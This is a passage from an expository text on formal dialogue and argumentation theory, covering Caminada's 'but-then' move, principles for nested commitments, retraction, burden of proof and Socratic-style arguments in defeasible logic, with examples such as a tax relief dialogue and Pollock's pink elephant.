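| Direction of reasoning | backwards, from a claim to the reasons for it | forwards, from a claim to its consequences |
| Who builds the path | the party that defends the claim | the party that opposes it |
| Where the path must end | in statements accepted as true, such as shared premises | in a contradiction, or in an undercutter of a rule that the claim depends on |
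| Who is bound if the path succeeds | both parties | possibly only the party that made the claim |

In his thesis, Caminada calls the backward direction abduction and the forward direction deduction. He dropped both labels in his 2006 account, which seems wise because a step that allows exceptions is not a deduction in the usual sense, even if it runs from a statement to its consequence.

The two moves give the opponent of a claim different work. When P builds a path of reasons for the tax relief, O only has to find a weak point in it. With but-then, O has to find the steps that lead from the tax relief to its consequences, and P looks for the weak point. An opponent who knows a great deal about European budget rules but nothing about the politicians' promise would therefore do better with but-then.

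The table's last row needs qualifying on both sides. In the first tax relief dialogue, P's path of reasons succeeded, but O conceded only the relief and never became committed to the promise. The parties share the whole path only if O concedes the reasons too. On the other side, Caminada says only that the opponent can remain uncommitted, and one of his examples shows when the opponent cannot.

In this example, P claims that a shipment of goods has arrived in the Netherlands. O replies with a but-then statement that there would be a customs declaration, and P concedes this. Nothing in P's position so far rules out a declaration, so O has to claim outright that there is none. When P asks why, O answers that no declaration appears in the information system. P concedes both claims and is now committed to there being a declaration and to there being none. But O is also committed to both claims,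 and had to give a reason for the first when P asked.

In the tax relief dialogue, O could avoid all such commitments because the path led back to the denial of P's own claim. An opponent who needs a fact from outside P's position has to put it forward and defend it.

### Asking why first

An opponent can also combine the two kinds of path, as Caminada shows with an argument about a man called Jack. P claims that Jack is a member of the Tuff-Tuff Club, a semi-illegal league of people who speed on Dutch roads. O asks why, and P answers that Jack drives illegally fast. O asks why again, and P answers that Jack drives a Ferrari and is involved in criminal affairs. P is now committed to four statements about Jack:

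- ttc: he is a member of the club.
- s: he drives illegally fast.
- f: he drives a Ferrari.
- c: he is involved in criminal affairs.

O now uses but-then. If Jack is a member, the police will be watching him (p), so O says "but-then ttc ⇒ p", and P concedes p. A criminal under police observation would not dare to speed, so O then says "but-then p ∧ c ⇒ ¬s", and P concedes ¬s. P is now committed to both s and ¬s.

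O's last move was legal only because P had mentioned Jack's criminal affairs in answer to a why question. If O had used but-then right after the opening claim, P would have been committed only to the membership, so O could have obtained p but not the step from p and c to ¬s.

The contradiction also concerns Jack's driving rather than his membership. P could give up the claim that Jack drives too fast and still believe that he is in the club, though P would have lost the only reason it gave for saying so. The opening questions therefore gave O more statements to argue from, but they also gave P more statements to choose from when repairing the contradiction.

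### But-then and resolve

Like but-then, Mackenzie's "resolve" confronts a party with what follows from its commitments, but Caminada mentions two main differences. In his example of "resolve", both parties end up committed to the consequence, whereas but-then may bind only one of them. Also, only but-then allows the other party to reply that the case is an exception. He adds that a speaker who claims a conditional bears the burden of proof, whereas the hearer bears it after a but-then move.

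The difference in who ends up committed is less firm than it looks. In Caminada's example, O has to take on commitments because O put forward the conditional and the consequence. But he acknowledges in a footnote that players of DC can also use "resolve" against an inconsistent store. The rules Yuan and colleagues list for their version of DC do not require a player who makes this demand to hold either of the conflicting statements.

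DC also includes yes-or-no questions, and under these rules O could use them to lead P towards a contradiction without claiming anything. O could ask whether a tax relief implies a budget deficit and, if P said yes, ask whether there will be a deficit. If P declined to commit itself, O could demand a resolution, because P's commitments immediately imply a deficit. P's answers would enter O's store as well, but O could withdraw them. O would reach the same result as with but-then, in more turns.

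This strategy depends on how P answers when asked whether tax relief implies a deficit. DC has only strict conditionals, so P would have to agree that tax relief always leads to a deficit. A careful P who thinks that it normally does would answer "no commitment", and O would get no further. With but-then, O can start from the rule with exceptions that P does accept. The firmer difference between the two moves is therefore that but-then allows exceptions.

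The drawback for O is that this gives P another way to avoid the conclusion. A party committed to p and p → q has to accept q or give up one of those commitments, but a party that accepts p and the rule p ⇒ q can keep both and still refuse q if it can explain why the rule does not apply in this case.

### Principles for nested commitments

Logicians commonly describe rational belief with four principles, K, D, 4 and 5, together called KD45. Under K, people believe what follows from their beliefs, and under D, their beliefs are consistent. Under 4, people who believe something also believe that they believe it, and under 5, people who do not believe something believe that they do not believe it. Commitments are not beliefs, so Caminada considers separately which principles hold for them. He proposes four, stated here for P, each of which also has a version with P and O swapped.

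| Principle | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | If P is committed to x and to "if x, then y", P is committed to y. | C_P(x) ∧ C_P(x → y) → C_P(y) |
| Consistency | P is not committed to a contradiction (⊥). | ¬C_P(⊥) |
| Awareness | If P is committed to x, O is committed to the statement that P is. | C_P(x) → C_O(C_P(x)) |
| Confidence | If P is committed to x, P is committed to the statement that O is too. | C_P(x) → C_P(C_O(x)) |

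**Closure** fails whenever a party has not yet drawn a consequence of what it has said. The principle covers only strict conditionals and should not be extended to defeasible rules. If P is committed to the tax relief and accepts that tax reliefs normally cause deficits, P is not committed to a deficit, because P may know of an exception. O only has a good reason to attribute this commitment to P, and does so with the but-then move.

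**Consistency** fails at turn 7 of the second tax relief dialogue. Like closure, it is a standard that parties can violate for a while.

If it were a law without exceptions that a person's commitments are consistent, Socratic questioning would be impossible. At turn 6, O claims that P, who is committed to tr, is also committed to ¬tr. P could answer that nobody can be committed to a contradiction, so O's claim must be false. The move that completes a contradiction would always fail, however good the argument for it.

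Awareness depends on how commitments arise. Caminada assumes that a party becomes committed through a public move, such as claiming or conceding, and that the other party shows that it has understood. A simple "uhum" or "yes, I see what you mean" is enough. Once O has responded to P's claim in this way, O can hardly deny that P made it. O has acknowledged C_P(tr) without agreeing to tr.

This principle also explains why Caminada leaves some nested commitments out of his lists. Once P has conceded the deficit, C_O(C_P(bd)) follows from C_P(bd), so writing it down adds nothing. But C_P(bd) does not follow from C_O(C_P(bd)), since O can say that P is committed to a deficit when P is not. If that inference were allowed, every but-then move would impose a commitment on the hearer, a reading Caminada rejects.

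Awareness fails if nobody could have noticed the commitment. For example, Walton and Krabbe's dark-side commitments do not come from any move in the dialogue, so the other party has nothing to acknowledge. Awareness can also fail if the other party doesn't hear a claim or gives no sign of understanding it.

In real conversation, such signs are often indirect. *Discourse Coherence, Reference Grounding and Goal Oriented Dialogue* (2020) discusses a task in which a director describes a patch of colour and a matcher has to find it. Although neither says "I accept your description", the matcher's request for clarification already implies that the director's description is usable. When "more greenish" comes up later, it picks out a patch from among the sky-blue ones they have agreed on, not the greenest patch in the display.

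Indirect signs make it harder to separate understanding from agreement. *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference* examines 43 examples from a collection of conversations about financial advice, and others from the literature. It argues that, in certain circumstances, a speaker may infer acceptance of a proposal when the other person simply moves on to a new topic. A speaker can infer "I agree" from "I understand" in the same way, so P might take O's "uhum" as a concession of the tax relief. A formal game avoids this problem by requiring O to use the separate move "concede".

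Another problem with awareness is that it generates endless nested commitments, because it applies to its own results. If P is committed to x, then O is committed to C_P(x), so P is committed to C_O(C_P(x)), and so on. A similar problem arises with beliefs. *An ascription-based approach to speech acts* argues that it is implausible for people to compute deeply nested beliefs whenever someone speaks, and proposes that a hearer should ascribe only a minimal set and work out further levels if needed. The same policy suits commitments. But-then needs only one level of nesting, so a game that uses it can ignore the rest.

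**Confidence** is the least plausible of the four as a general rule. When P claims that there will be tax relief, P does not claim that O already accepts this. If O accepted it, there would be no conflict of opinion and no reason for a persuasion dialogue.

Caminada therefore restricts the principle to conclusions that rest on what the legal theorist Jaap Hage calls social reasons. These are facts that most members of a group treat as reasons and expect other members to treat as reasons too. In Hage's example, when the wind suddenly rises and the sky darkens, most Dutch people take this as a reason to believe that it will soon rain, and think that others should believe it too. A group pressures members who disregard its reasons, by means ranging from avoidance and ridicule to banishment.

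Caminada gives the example of a scientist who carries out an experiment and draws conclusions according to the standards of the field. The scientist can assume that colleagues will become committed to those conclusions when they read the published result. A member of the public who does not share those standards is not bound in the same way.

Even within a group, the principle probably needs a further condition. Hage's reasons are defeasible, so two people can share them all and still reach different conclusions if one knows more. Someone who sees the sky darken may expect rain, while a neighbour who has just seen a reliable forecast of a dry evening does not. Both are reasoning as the group expects. The first should conclude only that the neighbour would need a reason for not expecting rain, not that the neighbour is committed to the claim that it will rain.

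But-then relies on shared rules in much the same way. P never said that tax reliefs cause deficits, so O can treat P as committed to there being a deficit only if both accept that tax reliefs normally cause one. Caminada considers the move most appropriate for shared rules, and gives the example of two lawyers bound by the general principles of their jurisdiction. If P has never accepted the rule O uses, and no group they both belong to recognises it, O has no good ground for saying that P implicitly holds the consequence.

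## How the answering party avoids the commitment

In the second tax relief dialogue, P concedes every consequence O puts forward and ends up contradicting itself. P can avoid this by producing an undercutter to one of O's rules, which lets P accept the rule's condition but refuse its consequence. P might also take back an earlier statement or argue that the consequence is false, although Caminada's dialogues show only undercutters.

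### The third tax relief dialogue

In a third version of the dialogue, P again predicts the tax relief and concedes the budget deficit. When O says that a deficit means a fine from Brussels, P replies that this rule does not apply, because France and Germany have deficits too. In the table, bd(F) and bd(G) stand for their deficits.

| Turn | Move | P's store | O's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P: claim tr | tr | empty |
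| 2 | O: but-then tr ⇒ bd | tr | C_P(bd) |
| 3 | P: concede bd | tr, bd | C_P(bd) |
| 4 | O: but-then bd ⇒ fb | tr, bd | C_P(bd), C_P(fb) |
| 5 | P: claim ¬[bd ⇒ fb] | tr, bd, ¬[bd ⇒ fb] | C_P(bd), C_P(fb) |
| 6 | O: why ¬[bd ⇒ fb] | tr, bd, ¬[bd ⇒ fb] | C_P(bd), C_P(fb) |
| 7 | P: because bd(F) ∧ bd(G) ⇒ ¬[bd ⇒ fb] | tr, bd, ¬[bd ⇒ fb], bd(F), bd(G) | C_P(bd), C_P(fb) |
| 8 | O: retract C_P(fb), concede tr | tr, bd, ¬[bd ⇒ fb], bd(F), bd(G) | C_P(bd), tr |

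P's store never contains fb. From turn 4 to turn 7, O maintains that P is committed to the fine, but P never grants this, and O withdraws the claim at turn 8. O is then admitting a mistake about what P's position implies, not taking back a prediction about Brussels.

P has not claimed that there will be no fine, either. The French and German deficits take away one reason for expecting a fine, much as the red lamp took away a reason for thinking the object was red. If O had other evidence, such as a letter from Brussels announcing the fine, P would need a different answer.

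P's wording at turn 5 is weaker than the formal claim. P says a deficit does not "necessarily" lead to a fine, but O never said it did. O could agree and still expect P to accept the fine, since a rule with exceptions holds in the normal case. To avoid the commitment, P has to say that this case is an exception.

The reason the table gives at turn 7 is also incomplete. Two more countries with deficits do not obviously make a fine less likely. P explains in the dialogue that the EU is unlikely to enforce a rule against the national interest of such dominant members, but neither store includes this explanation.

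The defence gives P three new commitments, which O can attack. O could ask for evidence that Germany has a deficit, or argue that the EU has spared large countries before and fined small ones anyway. If such an attack succeeded, the exception would fail and the rule about fines would apply again. O could also start another but-then move from the new commitments. For example, if Brussels does not punish deficits, lenders may demand higher interest, which may use up the money for the tax relief.

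### An exception written into the rule

In his thesis, Caminada gives a second example, a variation on the dialogue about Jack and the Tuff-Tuff Club. As before, P claims that Jack is a member (ttc), and O wants to show that the police will therefore be watching him (p). This time the rule itself mentions an exception. In small villages (sv) the police have never heard of the club, so O says

but-then ttc ∧ ∼sv ⇒ p

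The sign ∼ is a weaker kind of "not". ∼sv holds as long as nobody has established sv, so O does not have to show that Jack's case does not involve a small village. P has to be committed to ttc before O can make the move, but P does not have to be committed to ∼sv.

P replies by claiming sv. O concedes this and retracts C_P(p). The next step needed both p and Jack's criminal affairs, and the whole chain fails if any step fails, so O can no longer reach the contradiction about Jack's driving.

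P learned from O's move which fact would provide an escape. Once P claims sv, the parties can dispute its truth but not its relevance. In the tax relief dialogue, P had to defend both the facts about France and Germany and their relevance. Writing the exceptions into the rule therefore makes P's task easier, but nobody can list every exception in advance. Someone who stated the rule about fines might never have thought of France and Germany, and it would be unfair to commit P to the fine because of that oversight. A game needs to let P raise exceptions that are not written into the rule.

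### Who has to prove what

Caminada describes the burden of proof in two ways that seem to conflict. O has to defend C_P(fb), as any speaker has to defend a claim, and can lose the game by failing. But he also holds that P has to argue against the rule in order to avoid the commitment. The two statements are compatible if the burdens arise in order:

1. O points to a statement to which P is already committed, here the deficit, and to a rule that both parties accept.
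2. The rule applies unless someone shows otherwise, so P has to concede the fine or put forward an exception.
3. If O asks why the exception holds, P has to give a reason.
4. O can try to defeat this reason. If O fails, O has to withdraw C_P(fb).

Prakken's labels "in" and "out" can track this, although his games contain no but-then move. We can treat C_P(fb) as the main claim of a small dispute in which O is the defender. The claim is in after turn 4 and out after turn 5. It is in again after turn 6, because P has not yet answered the question, and out after turn 7. After each turn, the party currently losing has what Prakken calls a burden to attack.

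O would have a harder task after claiming the material conditional tr ⊃ bd, which is false only if there is tax relief but no deficit. P could ask why, and O would then need an economic argument, each premise of which P could question. If O instead says "but-then tr ⇒ bd", P cannot just express doubt and has to say what is unusual about this tax relief.

This gives O a considerable advantage, and so a motive to present a controversial claim as a rule that everyone accepts. If both parties do accept the rule, it seems fair to ask P for the exception, since P would rely on the same rule in other cases.

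Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, describes a similar shift of the burden. Wilma says that the fine skating weather will hold, because the almanac says so. Bruce replies, "So what?" Wilma points out that he usually trusts the almanac and asks why he does not trust it now. Bruce, who had only been asking questions, now has to justify his doubt. Krabbe uses the term "presumption" for a statement of this kind, which a party can withdraw only by giving a justification. A shared defeasible rule works in much the same way.

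### Rejecting the rule altogether

P might want to object to the general rule instead of pleading an exception. For example, P might think that tax reliefs do not normally cause deficits, because people spend more and the government recovers the money. The formula ¬[tr ⇒ bd] cannot express this objection, since it means only that the rule does not apply in the present case.

Caminada acknowledges the objection that O has introduced a new rule and ought to defend it. He replies by appealing to shared rules, and adds that some principles seem strong enough to put the burden on anyone who denies them. This reply is convincing for his two lawyers, who cannot reject a principle of their jurisdiction during a case. Krabbe would call such a principle an axiom if the parties have agreed to rely on it throughout the dialogue. Someone who gives up an axiom leaves that dialogue, but can still question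 the axiom elsewhere. For example, a principle of medicine may be an axiom among doctors and a topic of debate among philosophers.

The reply is much less convincing for tax relief and deficits, since people who disagree about tax policy often disagree about this connection. If P has never accepted the rule, O should have to claim it and give reasons for it, while still allowing for exceptions. Caminada's dialogues have no move for this. He also does not explain how to proceed when the parties disagree about whether they share a rule, although who bears the burden depends on the answer.

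Walton and Krabbe's game PPD has the opposite problem. Prakken points out in *Models of Persuasion Dialogue* that its players can challenge the unstated conditional behind an argument but cannot plead an exception to it. People do both in ordinary arguments, so a realistic game would need to allow both.

### Whether O should have conceded

At turn 8, O withdraws C_P(fb) and also concedes the tax relief, although the tax relief does not follow from anything P has said. P has given no reason to expect it, and neither party mentions the politicians' promise. P has only blocked one derivation of a contradiction from the tax relief. If that were enough, anyone could establish any claim by answering one bad objection to it.

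The dialogue about Jack ends more sensibly. O concedes the point about the small village and withdraws the claim that P is committed to police observation, but does not concede that Jack belongs to the club.

According to Caminada's 2006 account, once P has blocked O's route, O can try something else if the rules of the game allow backtracking, and otherwise O loses. Prakken defines backtracking as giving an alternative reply to the same move in a later turn. In the tax relief dialogue, O could return to the opening claim and ask "why tr", or point out a different consequence of the tax relief, much as Olga turned from the airbags to the car's top speed.

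The result of a game without backtracking depends as much on O's choice of objection as on P's claim. O may lose after starting with the fine, even though a better objection would have defeated the claim. Prakken thinks such strict rules may still be best when the parties have little time, because they keep people from wasting it. But a party that loses under such a rule need not accept the claim, since it may have had the stronger case.

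If O may backtrack, P cannot establish the tax relief just by answering objections, because O may always find another. Prakken observes that players learn from each other, ask other people and consult databases, so they rarely run out of attacks. To persuade O, P would do better to give reasons for the tax relief, as in the first dialogue. O also has a reason not to concede too early, because Prakken's rules do not let a party revoke a surrender. Once O has conceded tr, O can no longer go back and ask why.

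### Taking a statement back

When O brings up the fine, P could also retract bd, saying that there may be no deficit after all. O's step from the deficit to the fine would then lack its premise.

If P can always retract a concession, O can never refute P, because P can concede each consequence while it looks harmless and take it back when it becomes dangerous. Krabbe notes that Hamblin's game H has this problem, since both players can go on declaring "no commitment" forever. In one of his examples, a speaker admits that a certain man is trustworthy, hears that we must therefore accept the man's statement, and replies that perhaps he is not really trustworthy. The speaker has withdrawn an admission that the other party was relying on to build a case. An accurate record of the conversation does not help, because nobody disputes that the speaker made the admission.

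It would be just as unreasonable to forbid retractions. Krabbe counts giving up a thesis or a doubt as a retraction, so without retractions no dispute could end in agreement. He adds that someone who never gave way to a cogent argument would hardly be a reasonable discussant. People also need retractions to repair contradictions. In another of his examples, a man says he never answers a question and confirms that this is his answer. When the questioner points out that he has just answered one, he corrects himself: "Well, sometimes." A rule that held him to "never" would defeat the purpose of the question.

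Krabbe's solution, which develops his work with Walton, is to apply different rules to different kinds of statement.

| Kind of statement | May the party retract it? | Must the party justify the retraction? |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion: the party's own claim or reason | yes, but retracting the main claim loses the dispute | no |
| Free concession: a point granted without any special status | yes, if the dialogue is a permissive one | no |
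| Presumption: a point that stands until someone gives a reason against it | yes | yes |
| Principle or axiom: a deep conviction that has come to light, or a point agreed for the whole dialogue | not within the same dialogue | does not arise |

An allowed retraction can still weaken a party's position. A party that withdraws one reason also loses the reasons combined with it in the same argument. If O showed that Germany had balanced its budget and P withdrew bd(G), P would also lose bd(F), and O's question at turn 6 would be open again. A party that wants to reject an argument's conclusion must also withdraw one of the premises it has accepted, which may damage one of its own arguments.

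The deficit is probably a free concession, because P granted it at O's prompting and had no duty to defend it. Krabbe's rules would then let P retract it in a permissive dialogue. But P would still be predicting a tax relief, and tax reliefs would still normally cause deficits, so O could repeat "but-then tr ⇒ bd". P would then have to find an exception to that rule or give up the tax relief, so retracting the deficit would only delay that choice.

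This works only if O may repeat the move, which Prakken's 2005 rules forbid. But those rules also make it harder for P to retract the deficit, because a party can retract only in answer to "why", and nobody can ask "why" about a concession. A but-then game that let P withdraw concessions freely but barred O from repeating a move would be unfair to O.

Krabbe also proposes a procedure for when one party, say P, refuses to accept something that, according to the other party, O, P's position clearly implies. O may demand a rigorous dialogue on this point within the more permissive one. In the rigorous dialogue, neither party may retract anything except to end that dialogue. If O wins it, P has to concede the point and can later take the concession back only by also giving up one of the statements that O used to win.

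The proposal suits but-then in one respect. C_P(fb) is a claim about what P's position implies, and P could not retract bd, the deficit, while that claim is being discussed. But Krabbe's rigorous dialogues test what follows logically, and a fine does not follow logically from a deficit. O would have to replace bd ⇒ fb with a strict conditional, and P could then no longer argue that an exception applies. A suitable version would forbid retractions but allow undercutters. Krabbe does not describe such a version.

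### Arguing that the consequence is false

Suppose P accepts the deficit but says there will be no fine, because a well-informed official in Brussels has said so. This is a rebuttal rather than an undercutter, because it gives P a reason to expect no fine without explaining why the rule about fines would fail to apply. P's commitments to the tax relief, the deficit and the absence of a fine are consistent. If the official's word is better evidence than the general rule, it seems reasonable for P to refuse the commitment.

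Caminada mentions only undercutters in his discussion of but-then. The formal system in the same thesis deals with whole arguments that start from the other party's conclusions. P can undercut any defeasible step in such an argument, but cannot rebut a conclusion that O has derived from P's own statements. O is trying to show that P's position leads to a contradiction, and Caminada argues that a further argument for the opposite of one of O's intermediate conclusions would only reveal another contradiction. This reason is less convincing here because the official's word is independent evidence, whereas the further argument in the case Caminada discusses also builds on P's position.

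Caminada does allow P to rebut a part of O's argument that rests only on O's own premises. In the shipment example, O concludes that there is no customs declaration because none appears in the information system. P could answer by producing a paper declaration, which would remove one side of the contradiction without adding a new one.

The formal system also compares the strength of arguments, but at a different point. O's contradiction defeats P's argument only if it is at least as strong as the conclusions O took from P. If P has excellent reasons to expect tax relief and O's chain contains a weak step, P's argument is not defeated. But in the second and third dialogues P has given no reasons for the tax relief, so the stores contain nothing to compare O's chain with.

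In one of Prakken's examples, P defends a claim r, O puts forward a rule that leads to ¬r, and P replies by arguing that P's own rule has priority. In a but-then game, P could similarly argue that the official's word is more reliable than the general rule about fines, and O could dispute this. Caminada's dialogues contain no such exchange, so they do not show what should happen if the two reasons are equally strong. P should probably not be bound in that case, because a tie does not establish what O undertook to show, that P had to accept the fine.

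## S-arguments: assuming the other side's conclusions

In the but-then dialogues, O builds an objection one step at a time and P answers each step. O can also state the whole chain at once, as a single counterargument that starts from P's conclusions and ends in something P cannot accept. Caminada calls this a Socratic-style argument, or S-argument. In his thesis, he had called it a "hang yourself" argument, or HY-argument, because it gets a party to make an inference that discredits their own reasoning.

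Suppose P argues that Guus did not go to a football match, because phone records place his phone, and so normally Guus himself, at his mother's house during the game. O replies that Guus would then have missed the game altogether, since his mother's television is broken, and that this would be odd for such a keen fan. O can assume that Guus was at his mother's house without believing it. The assumption serves only to derive the contradiction that Guus did not watch the game and, being a fan, did watch it.

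Caminada calls a statement that O borrows in this way a "foreign commitment". O can borrow any of P's conclusions. Here O borrows an intermediate one, since P's final conclusion is that Guus was not at the match.

### How the wrong party loses

Most formal systems require every argument to start from premises that both parties accept as true. The shipment example from the but-then dialogues shows why this is a problem. This time P backs the claim that the goods have arrived (a) by saying that P's company ordered them three months ago (tma). O objects, as before, that there would then be a customs declaration (cd), but that none appears in the information system (¬is).

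O wants to start from a, but a is not a premise. O therefore has to derive it by repeating P's argument, and the objection becomes:

- tma ⇒ a
- a ⇒ cd
- ¬is ⇒ ¬cd

O's objection contains both cd and ¬cd, so it is self-defeating. Pollock's earlier system excludes self-defeating arguments before it compares the others, and Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor's system, as it appears in Caminada's thesis, also rejects them. Both systems therefore discard O's objection. Nothing else attacks a, so P's claim stands even though O has pointed out that P's position is incoherent.

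Rejecting self-defeating arguments usually makes sense. In another of Caminada's examples, P argues that John goes out every night, so he is probably a bachelor; that he wears a ring, so he is probably married; and that the earth is therefore flat. O answers only "Give me a break", and no further counterargument seems necessary.

O's objection about the shipment is different because O never accepts that the goods have arrived, and so never accepts that there is a declaration. As in the tax relief dialogue, only P ends up committed to both halves of the contradiction. Caminada concludes that the mistake is to represent O's objection as a self-defeating argument.

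If the system allowed it, O could avoid the problem in this example by reversing the second rule and arguing from the missing declaration to the missing goods. But this would not help with the tax relief, where every counterargument still has to go through the tax relief itself.

### Conclusions that remove their own support

Some S-arguments end in an undercutter instead of a contradiction. P says that tonight's football match threatens to cause riots (t), because Ajax is playing Feijenoord (af), its great rival. O replies that if there is such a threat, the government will send extra police (p), and the match will no longer be a threat. The argument uses three rules:

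- af ⇒ t
- t ⇒ p
- p ⇒ ¬[af ⇒ t]

The last rule attacks the first. Once there are enough police at the stadium, a match between these two clubs is no longer a reason to expect riots. If O has to derive t from af, O's argument undercuts one of its own rules, so the older systems reject it and P's warning stands.

O's argument seems good enough to stop P from concluding that there is a threat, but it does not support the opposite conclusion, that the evening will be quiet. If the government accepted O's reasoning, concluded that there was no threat and sent nobody, the match would be dangerous again.

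Pollock raised a similar but more controversial case. Robert says that the elephant beside him looks pink. Normally, if he says it looks pink, it does, and if it looks pink, it is pink. But Robert becomes unreliable in the presence of pink elephants. So if the elephant is pink, his statement is no reason to believe that it looks pink, and the first step of the argument fails.

Pollock held that we should accept neither that the elephant looks pink nor that it is pink. Prakken and Gerard Vreeswijk agreed about the second statement but thought we could still accept the first. They pointed out that the only argument attacking the first is self-defeating, and that "it is pink" does not follow deductively from "it looks pink".

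Caminada defends Pollock's verdict with a short dialogue. P says that the elephant looks pink. O asks whether it is then probably pink, and P can give no reason to deny this. O then reminds P of Robert's weakness, which leaves P with no grounds for the original statement.

The dialogue is persuasive as long as P has no reason to deny that the elephant is pink. But P might well have one, since elephants are hardly ever pink, and a pink lamp or a coat of dust could make a grey one look pink. P could then consistently accept Robert's report and refuse the step to "it is pink". Prakken and Vreeswijk are right that this position is available, but P needs an actual exception to the second rule to hold it, and the example doesn't include one. On the information given, Pollock's verdict seems better.

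Pollock changed his system to obtain this verdict. The new version amounts to preferred semantics, which selects the largest sets of arguments that have no internal conflict and counter every attack from outside. O's full argument about the elephant still defeats itself, so no such set contains it. But O's argument also defeats P's, and no other argument defeats O's. P's argument therefore has no defence, and the system does not accept that the elephant looks pink.

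In the new system, by contrast, O's full argument runs from the politicians' promise through the tax relief, the deficit and the fine to the conclusion that there will be no tax relief. P's argument for the tax relief rebuts this conclusion and so defends itself. The system accepts the tax relief, the deficit and the fine, and rejects only O's final conclusion.

Caminada objects that O has done the same thing in both cases and that the system should treat them alike. A defender of Pollock could point to the difference between undercutters and rebuttals, but it does not justify the result. The elephant argument ends in an undercutter and the tax relief argument in a rebuttal, and these normally work differently. However, when two equally strong arguments rebut each other, the cautious course is to accept neither, whereas here P wins outright.

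### Marking what O has borrowed

Caminada's solution lets O assume P's conclusion without deriving it, and records what depends on the assumption. Pollock's system already allowed a kind of assumption, which he called a supposition. For example, say that Dutch people and Norwegians usually like ice-skating, and that Sven is either Dutch or Norwegian. If we suppose that he is Dutch, we can conclude that he probably likes ice-skating, and we can conclude the same if we suppose that he is Norwegian. We can therefore draw that conclusion without either supposition.

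Pollock's suppositions do not help O, though. If O knows for certain that there is no customs declaration, O can still suppose that the goods have arrived and derive that there is a declaration. But in Pollock's system, whatever holds without a supposition also counts against what O derives under one. The known absence of a declaration therefore rebuts the derived declaration, and O's argument defeats itself again.

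In Caminada's extended system, each line of an argument has three parts: a statement, its strength, and the set of foreign commitments it depends on. A premise depends on none, a borrowed statement depends on itself, and a statement derived by a rule inherits the dependencies of the statements it uses. The table shows O's objection to the shipment claim, with strengths chosen for illustration.

| Line | Statement | Strength | Rests on | How O obtains it |
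|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬is | ∞ | nothing borrowed | premise |
| 2 | ¬cd | 0.8 | nothing borrowed | ¬is ⇒ ¬cd |
| 3 | a | ∞ | a | borrowed from P |
| 4 | cd | 0.9 | a | a ⇒ cd |

The highest possible strength is written ∞, and a derived statement is only as strong as the weakest step in its derivation. The argument still contains both cd and ¬cd, but it no longer defeats itself, because an ordinary rebuttal can attack only statements that do not depend on conclusions assumed from the other side.

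O's argument S-rebuts P's argument if it meets three conditions:

1. It contains a statement and its negation, and at least one of the two rests on a foreign commitment.
2. P's argument contains every foreign commitment on which the two statements rest, as a conclusion that P has not borrowed.
3. The weaker of the two statements is at least as strong as the weakest of those conclusions in P's argument.

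Suppose P's rule about orders, and therefore P's conclusion a, has a strength of 0.6. The weaker half of O's contradiction has a strength of 0.8, so O's argument defeats P's. If the information system were less complete and line 2 had a strength of 0.6, the two arguments would be equally strong and defeat each other. Caminada calls P's side of this tie a reverse S-rebuttal. If line 2 had a strength of 0.5, O's argument would have no effect on P's.

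The borrowed statement has the highest strength because O is only supposing it. If O's copy of a kept P's strength of 0.6, nothing O derived from it could be stronger than 0.6, so O could at best tie, however weak P's argument was.

The conditions for an S-undercut are similar. O's argument must contain an undercutter that rests on at least one foreign commitment and attacks a defeasible rule in P's argument. P's argument must have those foreign commitments among its conclusions, and the undercutter must be at least as strong as the weakest of them. A tie is enough for O because there is no reverse S-undercut. In the framework Prakken presents, by contrast, undercutters succeed regardless of strength.

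With these definitions, O can answer the warning about riots by borrowing t and deriving p and then ¬[af ⇒ t]. O can answer the claim about the elephant by borrowing "it looks pink". If all the rules are equally strong, both objections defeat P's argument outright. The objection to the tax relief only ties with P's argument, but under grounded semantics a tie is enough to keep the tax relief from being accepted. P therefore does not establish the claim in any of the three cases, as Caminada wanted.

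### The limit on nesting

The second condition for an S-rebuttal is that P must not have borrowed the conclusion that O borrows. Without this restriction, the parties could go on indefinitely borrowing conclusions that the other had only borrowed. In the shipment example, O derives a customs declaration from P's claim. P may not treat this declaration as O's view and derive a contradiction from it, because it is a consequence of P's own claim and O never endorsed it.

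P may still borrow claims that O has put forward independently. O does hold that there is no declaration, because O borrowed nothing to argue for it in line 2. P could therefore reply that if there were no declaration, the customs office would have telephoned by now, but it has not.

The restriction limits nested commitments to two levels, such as C_O(C_P(x)). Caminada says that people rarely go deeper in actual discussions, and that deeper nesting is not worth the technical difficulties. This seems reasonable, since "you think that I think that you think it has arrived" is hard to follow.

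### What happens to arguments that really are incoherent

O's objection about the shipment cannot S-rebut itself. It would have to state twice that the goods arrived, once as a statement borrowed from someone else and once as its own conclusion. Caminada's definition of an argument requires different lines to contain different statements, so no argument can include both. For the same reason, no argument can S-undercut itself. Caminada introduces this requirement only to avoid redundancy, but both results depend on it.

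An S-argument can still defeat itself in the ordinary way. Suppose O borrows the other side's conclusion that the shipment arrived, uses a rule to infer from it that there is a declaration, and also presents strong evidence that the rule does not apply to shipments of this kind. O is then responsible for the contradiction, because it both uses the rule and denies that it applies.

Caminada also proves that every self-defeating argument in the extended system has an attacker that nothing defeats. The attacker is built only from the incoherent party's own statements. There are two cases.

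If an argument rebuts itself, it contains some statement and its negation, both as its own conclusions. Anyone can form an S-argument by borrowing only these two statements. This S-argument contains a contradiction that rests entirely on foreign commitments, and it has the highest possible strength, so it S-rebuts the incoherent argument.

An argument undercuts itself when it uses a defeasible rule and also concludes that the rule does not apply. Anyone can assume that conclusion, and the resulting one-line argument S-undercuts the incoherent argument.

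Finally, nothing defeats these replies. Ordinary rebuttals and undercutters attack defeasible steps, and the replies have none. An S-argument has to borrow one of its target's own conclusions, but the replies have no conclusions of their own because every statement in them is borrowed. That leaves a reverse S-rebuttal, which requires a tie. To tie with a reply of the highest strength, an argument would have to contain both contradictory statements with the certainty of premises, which is impossible because the system requires the premises to be consistent.

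With this result, self-defeating arguments need no special treatment. In the earlier example, a person trusts both John and Mary, concludes that the object is red and not red, and uses the contradiction to attack a sound argument about the weather. A listener can now reply, "You say that it is red, and you say that it is not." Nothing defeats this reply, so grounded semantics accepts it in the first round. The reply defeats the attack on the weather argument, so grounded semantics can accept the weather argument in the second round if nothing else attacks it. Pollock's earlier system reached the same outcome only by excluding self-defeating arguments from the start.

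### A worked example

Caminada tests the system on an example with one premise, A, and three rules of equal strength:

- A ⇒ B
- B ⇒ ¬A
- A ⇒ C

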